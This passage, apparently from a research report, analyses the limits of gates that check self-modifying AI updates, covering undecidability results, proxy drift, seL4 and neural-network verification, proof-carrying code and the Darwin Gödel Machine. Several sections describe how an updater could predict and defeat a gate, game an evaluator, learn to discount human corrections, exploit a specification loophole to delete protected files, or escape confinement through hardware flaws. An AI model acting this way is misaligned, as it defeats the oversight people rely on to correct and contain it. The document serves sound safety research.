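| Reject | 1 | 1, better than *p* | The gate isn't complete |

This requires *q* to refer to its own text. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist, and a Gödel machine contains a description of itself in the same way. The gate always finishes, so *q* does too. If developers add a special rule for *q*, they have a new gate, and someone can build a new candidate around it.

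Although this score is artificial, the argument works for any true score, such as a success rate or an expected reward, that depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one possible program above another. Designers can still choose which mistake the gate makes. A gate that rejects *q* misses an improvement but may still be sound, and for safety that is usually the better mistake.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a concrete candidate that uses the gate against itself. They see this as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, where a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task well. The comparison is loose, because a system that games a test tries to pass it, while *q* does the opposite of whatever the gate predicts. But both depend on predicting the gate's decision, and an AI system may be able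 to do that without a copy of the gate's code, by learning from past decisions or from a reviewer's comments.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping the gate secret

No program can judge every candidate correctly, and Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always find even one improvement in a list that contains one. This holds even if the program receives the code that generates the proposals.

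They construct a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. All the other proposals are copies of the current program, which scores 0. If the search program picks the first proposal, it has picked something no better than the current program. If it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help. A gate might toss coins and make the right decision at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. If it tossed ten coins, there would be only 1,024 possible sequences, so an ordinary program could try them all and accept if at least half led the gate to accept. That program would always be right, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues' statistical gate doesn't contradict this, because it limits only the chance of false approvals and may reject any number of real improvements.

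Keeping the gate secret may prevent an updater from constructing a candidate like *q*, but the gate would still classify that candidate incorrectly. A gate that stores earlier cases has the same weakness, since for every state of its memory there is a candidate it classifies incorrectly.

Moser and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to check their theorems about gates and searches, as well as a positive result about limited searches. Their Lean proofs don't cover the result on randomised gates or the one on drift described below, which both have short written proofs.

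### Limits on time and proposals

A search for a better program can be both sound and complete if it has fixed limits. It considers a fixed number of proposals and allows a fixed number of steps to generate each one. It runs each proposal for at most *T* steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current program within that time. If any proposal within these limits scores higher, the search finds one.

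The trick with *q* no longer works. Suppose *T* is a million steps and there are a hundred proposals. The search can take more than a hundred million steps, so a candidate that runs a copy of it can't finish within its own limit of a million. It scores 0 and the search passes over it. The limits needn't be the same every time, as long as the search program can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, but only if there are finitely many possible actions and observations and the designers have an exact, computable model of the environment. The gate then has to consider every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10²⁰ histories, so a gate might satisfy the theorem and still be far too slow to use.

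The guarantee also applies only to the proxy score, which here is success within the time limit. A candidate that needs *T* + 1 steps to reach the right answer counts as a failure.

### How accepted updates can lower the true score

Over several updates, the gap between the two scores can grow. Suppose that an agent has ten tasks, and its true score is the number it eventually gets right. The gate stops each task after a time limit, so the proxy score counts only tasks the agent gets right in time. At first the agent gets all ten right, but too slowly for any to count. Each update then makes one task fast enough and breaks another:

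| Updates accepted | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because each raises the proxy score by 1. It can't detect the losses because every task that an update breaks was already too slow to count toward that score. The proxy score rises from zero to half its maximum, while the agent goes from getting every task right to getting half of them right.

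This can happen without trickery, since the gate is sound and complete for the score it measures and nothing in the updates refers to the gate. A proxy can also leave out things other than time. If a gate measures how well an agent writes code but not whether it asks permission before deleting files, updates could improve the code while making the agent less likely to ask.

Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for routine checks and a longer one occasionally. In the example, a long enough limit would show that the original version gets ten tasks right and the latest only five. But any limit misses whatever takes longer, and nobody knows how fast the gap between the scores could grow if the updater learned to predict the longer checks.

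### Why a gate that demands proof misses improvements

A gate can avoid false approvals by accepting a candidate only with a proof that the candidate's true score is higher, as the Gödel machine does. This works if the proof system is reliable. But according to Moser and colleagues, such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, however long anyone searches for proofs.

The reason is that a computer could list every update such a gate would ever accept, by going through all possible proofs one at a time, but no computer can list every real improvement. Suppose one could. Take any program A, and let the current program run A to the end and then output 1. On the simple true score used earlier, the current program scores 1 if A finishes and 0 if A runs forever. Let the candidate just output 1, so that it is an improvement only if A never finishes.

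We could run A while checking the list of improvements for this pair of programs. If the list were complete, either A would eventually finish or the pair would appear, so this procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Any list that a computer can produce must therefore leave out some real improvements. It must leave out infinitely many, because if it left out only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand to complete it.

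In this example, the hard part is proving that the old program is bad. The same reasoning applies to safety, where the hard part is usually proving that the new program is good. Program B from earlier never opens the valve if A never finishes. A gate that accepts only programs proved never to open the valve must therefore reject infinitely many programs that would never open it.

As Steinhardt thought, this may not be a great loss. The missing improvements could be a small share of the changes anyone would want, and a system can often rewrite a change in a form that's easier to prove. The theorem doesn't show how large the loss would be, which depends on how hard useful changes are to prove in practice.

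### Gates that judge by appearance

Most automatic checks in use measure some features of a change and accept it if it looks safe enough, without proving that it is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* examines whether such a check could let a system keep improving forever while the total risk stayed limited. To limit the total risk, the check has to become stricter over time. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike, it also rejects more and more of the safe ones. For most ways of spreading the risk over the rounds of changes, the check eventually stops accepting improvements, but there are exceptions where the permitted risk per round shrinks slowly enough.

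The effect can be large even over a limited period. Suppose the gate gives each change a safety rating, ratings follow a bell curve, and safe changes rate one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. The designers plan a million rounds and want to expect at most one false approval, even if every proposed change is unsafe. The gate can then accept only one unsafe change in a million, which requires a threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, so only about 87 in a million safe changes pass. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 in a million, with no false approvals.

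The comparison depends heavily on how well the ratings distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones. By the same calculation, about 3,000 in a million safe changes would pass if the ratings of the two groups differed by two standard deviations, and about 600,000 if they differed by five. A good enough classifier could therefore serve for a long time. But the differences measured in three test systems were below 0.1 standard deviations, at which only one or two safe changes in a million would pass. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports tests of classifiers in 18 configurations, with differences of up to two standard deviations. None of them both limited the risk and allowed continued improvement.

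### Whether safety survives the next update

Developers cannot, in general, use an algorithm to predict what an update rule will do instead of checking every version. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves this in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treating an update rule as a program that turns any system into its successor. For some update rules, no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the system and its successor are both safe or both unsafe.

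The proof uses Rice's theorem a second time. If a successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour, then "the update leaves this system's safety unchanged" is a property of behaviour. The theorem applies as long as some systems have this property and others lack it.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that the question stays undecidable when the current version is known to be safe, but this doesn't follow for every rule the theorem covers. In the paper's example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update leaves it able to answer at most one. The update therefore makes every safe system unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" would be correct for these systems.

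The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a system counts as safe if it keeps a valve closed when the input is "Monday", and each successor does on Monday what its predecessor would have done on Tuesday. Even if developers know that the current version is safe, no algorithm can work out what every such system would do on Tuesday.

A system's safety can sometimes be certified permanently while its behaviour is still changing. For example, a system could keep gaining new skills while a fixed filter blocked every command to open the valve. If the system couldn't alter or bypass the filter, one proof about the filter would cover all later versions. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that permanent certification is possible only once behaviour has stopped changing is therefore too strong. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that the theorem doesn't apply if developers restrict the permitted changes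 enough, and that it doesn't show self-modifying systems to be unsafe.

The paper also argues that supervision by another AI doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would also be a self-modifying general AI and would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, and a simple checker can verify a proof that it couldn't have found.

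Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is stronger. A checker that only observes how a system responds to a finite set of inputs will pass a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. The system could change after every round of tests and pass each time without ever being safe. A proof about the code doesn't have this weakness.

### When test results stop being evidence

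Test results are useful only if good performance on a limited number of examples is evidence of good performance elsewhere. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how self-modification can undermine that evidence.

In standard learning theory, a learner sees examples and picks a model from a fixed family. If the family isn't too flexible and there are enough examples, the learner will probably pick a model almost as good as the best in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. The usual measure of flexibility, or capacity, is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family can match every possible set of labels.

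Suppose the learner sorts points on a line into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can match any labels on two points, and one of degree 99 can match any labels on a hundred. If a learner with a hundred examples uses degree 99, a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything, because it could have fitted random labels equally well.

If the learner can modify itself by raising the degree whenever this improves its results on the examples, each change looks like progress. But without a limit, its capacity grows until good results on the examples are no longer evidence that it will do well on new ones. Wang and colleagues call this conflict between improving an agent's own measure of success and preserving the conditions for reliable learning the "utility-learning tension". A coding agent that keeps adding tools and templates until it passes a visible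 set of tests could have the same problem.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if all the models the agent could ever reach, taken together, have limited capacity. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because an agent that can move through infinitely many families may have an unlimited choice of models even if each family contains a single model and so has zero capacity.

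The proposed gate accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin, beyond what chance could explain, and it must keep the agent within a family of models that the designers chose in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least the margin. If the error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best achievable rate is 10 per cent and the margin is 1 percentage point, the gate will accept at most 20 changes.

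This gate prevents the kind of drift in the ten-task example because its proxy is a fair sample of the true score. The validation examples come from the same unchanging source as the cases the agent will face. Real agents often influence the data they receive and meet new situations, so the guarantee may not apply to them. The agent must also be unable to loosen either condition. Wang and colleagues suggest a fixed gate, outside enforcement or a further gate that checks changes to this one, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gate.

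Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, which has to hold for even the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks often do well on new examples even though the theory gives no useful guarantee for them.

In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) suggest that self-modification could also make a system impossible to correct. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections could gradually edit its learning rule to give corrections less weight. It would keep getting better at its tasks and might pass every test of its present behaviour, but people would have less and less influence over it. A gate could check for this by giving a modified copy corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. So far the evidence is a small study with synthetic data. The theorem about capacity doesn't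 establish the danger either, since an agent with a very limited family of models could also learn to ignore corrections.

### Particular programs, restricted changes and human judgement

The theorems about gates are worst-case results. They show that for any given gate, some candidate defeats it, but not that a real updater would ever propose that candidate. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, makes a related objection to using Rice's theorem against AI safety, which is that developers need to understand only the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof, and engineers have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

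A LessWrong discussion, *design implement and verify*, adds that engineers develop software along with an understanding of why it works, rather than trying to verify an arbitrary program afterwards. One commenter also argues that Rice's theorem no longer matters if we consider only programs that fit in the universe. That is true in principle, because a finite number of programs has a finite list of correct answers. But nobody could compile or store that list, just as no computer can work through every chess position.

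The point about engineering is a good one for software that people write, but it is weaker for a system that writes its own updates, since the system may choose them for their high scores rather than because anyone can verify them. It is weaker still for further training, because nobody designs the individual weights. Developers could allow only changes that are easy to check, such as adjusting settings within fixed limits, or require the system to supply a proof. Either restriction would rule out some improvements, but the automatic check could then be sound.

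The gate could also consult a person. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover this case, because such a gate isn't just a computer program. This doesn't show that people would judge better. An updater could learn to predict a human reviewer too, and people have time to examine only a few of the updates a fast system might propose. But people can notice that a proxy has left out something important and change what the gate measures, which a fixed gate can't do.

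## What formal verification can cover in practice

The strongest example of formally verified working software is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers proved correct in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Engineers have changed seL4 many times since then and repaired the proof as they went, so it shows what verification can achieve and how much work it takes to keep a proof valid while the software changes.

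### What the proof of seL4 covers

seL4 leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs that run on top of it. Each program can use only the memory and devices it has rights to. This keeps the kernel small: Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its length as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

The proof connects descriptions of the kernel at several levels of detail, as Klein and colleagues explained in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014). The top level is an abstract specification of what each operation should do, followed by a more detailed design and then the C code. The researchers proved that each level does only what the level above allows. For some processors, an automatic tool also shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

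Further proofs show that, under the specification, a program can't change data or learn another program's data without permission, or interfere with another program's access to resources. Since the code does only what the specification allows, it enforces these security properties too.

The proofs about the seL4 kernel don't depend on how the programs running on it behave. A self-modifying AI could rewrite itself completely, and seL4 would still confine it to the memory and devices it had rights to. But the AI could misuse those rights, for example by sending a harmful message over a network it was allowed to use.

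Testing and early use had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. People have found defects in the parts that the proofs don't cover.

### Assumptions and cost

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs of the seL4 kernel don't cover. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level assembly (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as modelled, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

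Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. They also don't hold if a program can make the hardware misbehave, as in the Rowhammer attack, which changes memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A capable AI trying to escape would have good reason to look for hardware weaknesses like this, since it couldn't find weaknesses in the verified code.

The proof is much longer than the program. In 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 were verified, and the proof had 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. The proofs now run to well over a million lines. Klein and colleagues estimate that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and 20.5 to prove correct, including 9 spent on tools that other projects could reuse.

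Larger systems are even harder to verify. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Dividing a system into parts reduces this effort only if the parts are independent.

### What engineers must prove again after a change

Klein and colleagues describe four changes to seL4, all made before AI could help with the proofs:

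| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | A day's work | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months' work | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use reply permissions | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

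The last change was small but took a lot of effort to verify because it broke invariants that every operation has to preserve. The kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions. The change required it to do so in the middle of passing a message, which made some of the facts that the old proof relied on untrue. In the original work, invariants accounted for 80 per cent of the effort of proving that the detailed design matched the specification.

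A code change can even break the proof without affecting what the program does. The forum post *L4v CRefine Failures Caused by Kernel Code Modifications* describes a rewrite of part of a C function that left the compiled code identical. The proof still failed, probably because it followed the steps of the old source code.

The work involved discourages verification. When Klein and colleagues wrote, the fastest unverified version of seL4 could pass a message in 188 processor cycles and the verified version took 227. The team could have verified the remaining optimisations but didn't think every small gain was worth the effort. Developers of a self-improving AI would face the same choice far more often. A change to the updater could also be small but, like the reply permissions, affect everything that earlier proofs relied on. Pu and colleagues warn that such changes may invalidate earlier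 verification.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

People wrote each step of a kernel's code for a reason, and a proof can follow those reasons. A trained network has only numbers, so verifiers usually prove a simpler property, such as that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. The most common property is local robustness, which means that, for an image *x* and a small number ε, the network still gives the image the same label if no pixel value changes by more than ε.

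The usual method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Take a tiny network with an input *x* between −1 and 1:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = 1.5 − a − b

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is always positive. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so this calculation shows only that *y* is at least −0.5. This bound is too loose because it allows *a* and *b* to both be 1, which can't happen. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, then *b* is 0 and *y* is at least 0.5. If *x* is below 0, then *a* is 0 and *y* is again at least 0.5. This proves the property, but a network with many such units may need an enormous number of splits.

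Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The next year's report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers 13 tools and 30 sets. The networks in 2026 included:

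| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its category |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules for given flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | The same |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

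The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. This 94 per cent rate can't be assumed to hold for other networks, because the designers chose problems that suited the competition. For instance, they made the transformers unusually small because transformers are hard to verify. The largest network in the table had been a competition problem since 2022.

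Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One network in the 2026 report labels 83.5 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, the label is correct and a verifier can prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 would alter it. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels labels only 57 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent.

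Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. These tools are large programs that nobody has verified, unlike the small checkers that proof-based safety relies on. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

Large language models have billions of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main verification methods still apply only to small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties of much larger models will become feasible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limiting the probability of bad behaviour instead of ruling it out. Someone would still have to define which outputs count as bad.

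### Why "does not cause harm" is a different kind of property

Local robustness is easy to specify because it involves only the network's inputs and outputs. Harm depends on what happens after the output leaves the network, which a description of the network doesn't include.

The sentence filter in the competition shows how large the gap is. It is meant partly to help stop medical chatbots from giving harmful advice. Its designers took sentences from a medical dataset and generated other wordings with the same meaning. A separate language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the designers drew the smallest box containing all its variants. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter puts every point in the box in the same category.

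A successful proof shows that the filter is consistent within the box. This is useful because rewording a request is a common way to get past a filter. But even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the chatbot is safe. It wouldn't show that the category was right, that every rewording falls inside the box, or that the chatbot's answer will do the patient no harm. The proof also doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers.

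### Proposals to base AI safety on proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should write both software and proofs, and that computers should run only software whose proof passed a simple check. They hoped AI could extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues set out their more general framework of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

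Heiser, who works on software verification, points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. The researchers who verified the seL4 kernel could only choose particular properties, such as confidentiality, and prove those. This works for a kernel because its job is limited, but nobody would know when the list of properties for a general AI was complete.

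The world model raises a similar problem. The seL4 Foundation accepts that a proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means. For a kernel, these assumptions mostly concern a processor with a published description. For an AI that runs a laboratory or advises a government, they would also concern biology and human behaviour.

Proofs about a system's separate parts may not establish how the whole system will behave. In a keynote listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that the whole can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

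Defenders of formal verification rightly point out that a proof lets reviewers concentrate on a short list of assumptions, when otherwise any of thousands of lines of code might contain the fatal mistake. Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company builds products on seL4, argues in another keynote that security doesn't require perfection, only that attacks cost more than they are worth. That is reasonable for human attackers who can choose another target, but less reassuring for an AI that is trying to escape the particular system that confines it.

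The clearest results since the proposals have been in ordinary software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, supports the verification of seL4 and the development of LionsOS, an operating system built on it, through its PROVERS programme. A German agency, Cyberagentur, funds the verification of LionsOS, and Heiser expects that verification to be finished in 2027. The company Galois used a tool that matured during PROVERS to verify a network driver for a deployed system. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced a completed confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, a widely used type of processor. This work helps with cybersecurity, the part of the problem that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with. It provides better software for an AI to run on but doesn't specify what the AI should do.

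### Updates that carry their own proofs

seL4's engineers repair one large proof after each change. A self-modifying system could instead attach a separate proof to every update, an idea that George Necula published in 1997 as proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

1. People write a fixed safety rule.
2. The updater writes new code and a proof that the code obeys the rule.
3. A small, fixed checker works out from the code what the proof has to establish, and checks every step.
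4. If the proof is valid, the system installs the code. Otherwise it keeps the old version.

Nobody has to trust the updater, because if it alters the code after writing the proof, the proof will no longer be valid unless the new code also obeys the rule.

Suppose a rule limits an agent to spending $100 on a task. Its current code makes up to 40 calls to a paid service, at no more than $2 each, so it can't spend more than $80. The agent now writes an update that retries each failed call up to twice. In the worst case, the new code makes 120 calls and spends $240, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the update. The agent can fix this by capping the total at 50 calls. The code then can't spend more than $100, the proof is easy, and the checker accepts it. But the proof assumes that a call never costs more than $2, so it no longer guarantees the limit if the service raises its price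 above that.

The method suits some kinds of change much better than others:

| What changes | What a proof could show | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code | The code never writes outside its own folder | Well, if the code is small and clear |
| Permissions | The new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused | Well, and often automatically |
| Resource limits | Total spending or memory use stays under a cap | Well, if prices and sizes are known |
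| Prompts and memory | The text is in the right place and not too long | Poorly, because its effect depends on the model |
| Weights | Small changes to an input don't change the output | Only for small networks and narrow properties |

For new weights, the practical alternative is to leave the model unproved and check what it does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must prove, before it can carry out an operation, that the operation respects the agreed constraints in every case its model allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and controls access to the operation. Changing the agent's weights does not affect this protection, as long as the agent cannot bypass the Airlock and the constraints cover what matters.

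*Keel* (2026) applies proof-carrying code to the Linux kernel. Linux lets users load small extensions into the kernel if an automatic verifier can establish that they are safe, but the verifier rejects some safe extensions because it can't work out why they are safe. Proof-carrying code lets an extension supply the missing argument, so the kernel can accept more safe extensions without accepting more unsafe ones. *Keel* presents a new checker for these arguments and proves that it never accepts an invalid one and that its running time and memory use stay within set limits. *Keel* also reports bugs in an existing system, BCF, which shows that even small checkers need to be verified.

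Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents that change themselves. *L3M* (2026), which cites Necula's work, presents a verifiable scaffold for agents that extend and improve themselves. The agents in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) can rewrite their tools and their methods for finding proofs, but a fixed program, using Lean, decides whether they have solved a theorem. An agent can't get credit for a false proof, however much it changes. This guarantee covers only the agent's answers, and the agent can update itself without a proof that the new version is safe.

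Other systems keep a fixed core without proving anything about it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte. The core also limits spending and hides the tests used for grading. If a change produces a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it for human review, or for three automatic checks when it runs unattended. This design is sensible and much easier to build than a verified one, but its protection depends on the core having no exploitable bugs.

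### What changes when AI writes the proofs

AI has made proofs much faster to write. According to slides from Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety check for the programming language Move. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Claude and Gemini also helped write the proofs for *Keel*. Lean checks every step, so no one had to trust either model.

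AI may help most with repairing proofs after a change. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes verifying the compiled code of xv6, a small teaching operating system. Any edit to the source can shift addresses throughout the compiled program and break proofs everywhere, and few people would have the patience to fix them. After each edit, an AI agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. If this works for larger systems, requiring a new proof after every update to a scaffold could become practical.

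Language models are also getting better at proving theorems about seL4 itself, which Zhang et al. (2026) attempted in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. By mid-2026, a language model combined with older automatic tools could prove up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. In these tests, people had already decided what to prove, whereas most of the original work on the design was finding the right invariants. However, the xv6 project suggests that AI can now help with whole kernels too.

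AI can write verifiers too. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 neural-network competition, over two months under the direction of two people. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers. AI-written verifiers may speed up research on neural networks, but they don't broaden the range of properties that researchers can state about those networks.

Reading the specification carefully matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose the rule is that an agent must never delete a file marked "protected". An update could satisfy it by removing the mark from every file, and the proof would be short and correct. The checker would accept the proof because the rule doesn't require files to stay marked. If the AI also writes the specification, the gap might go unnoticed until the agent deletes something important.

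Engineers who use AI for formal verification keep people involved in deciding what to prove. In a talk at the 2026 seL4 summit, John Hatcliff described AI agents that write models, code and proofs for systems built on seL4, with set points at which people specify and validate the required properties. AI can also suggest missing requirements or look for cases where a rule permits something bad. But a person still has to decide whether such a case is acceptable, and a proof assistant such as Lean can't check that decision.

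## Experiments with AI systems that rewrite their own code

The best-known experiment with self-modification is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change to its code on a set of programming problems instead of proving that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't be proved helpful in practice. For instance, a new testing tool may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

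### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a prompt and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other displays files or overwrites them whole. The language model's weights never change, but the agent can edit the Python code around it. Each round produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive, a store of earlier agents.
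2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a problem that the parent failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems, and another 50 if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

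This is a very loose gate, since it rejects only broken agents. Scores matter at the start of the next round, when the system picks a parent at random but favours agents with high scores and few children. If an agent solves a share α of its problems and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its problems and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent next.

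Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot tests whether it can write short programs in several languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

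The useful changes were ordinary engineering. Agents gave themselves a tool for replacing a few lines instead of a whole file. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a language model pick the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

### How much the self-modification contributed

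The scores alone don't show that the agents got better at improving themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
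| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version, the starting agent wrote every change, so later agents could get better at solving problems but couldn't use their new skills to produce the next change. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the gain therefore came from a search that needs no self-modification. This version also cost less to run on SWE-bench, about $10,000, so the comparison wasn't at equal cost.

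There is some direct evidence that the agents became better editors. In the full system, 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent wrote every change. Nearly half the new agents couldn't continue the process, but the system could always return to an earlier version in its archive.

The Polyglot results also show how scores on the problems that guide a search can overstate an agent's improvement. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 problems that guided the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. The gain was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. The remaining gain is unlikely to be luck, since three separate Polyglot runs gave similar results.

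### Present scores and future descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score will also be better at modifying itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. They also tested the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a 2025 system that always modifies its best agent so far, and found correlations of 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. Even at the highest of these correlations, an agent's score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best scores.

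The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 problems and its descendants solved 30 of 100, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 52 of 100. A has the better score on its own, but its pooled rate is 35 per cent and B's is 50 per cent, so the system is more likely to modify B. The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, which lets it stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

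The pooled ratings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score. To keep the comparison fair, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left the best descendant's own branch out of the rating. Results from other descendants unsurprisingly help, but a new agent has no descendants, so its rating depends on its own score alone. This is a problem for any gate that has to judge a change before anyone has seen what it leads to.

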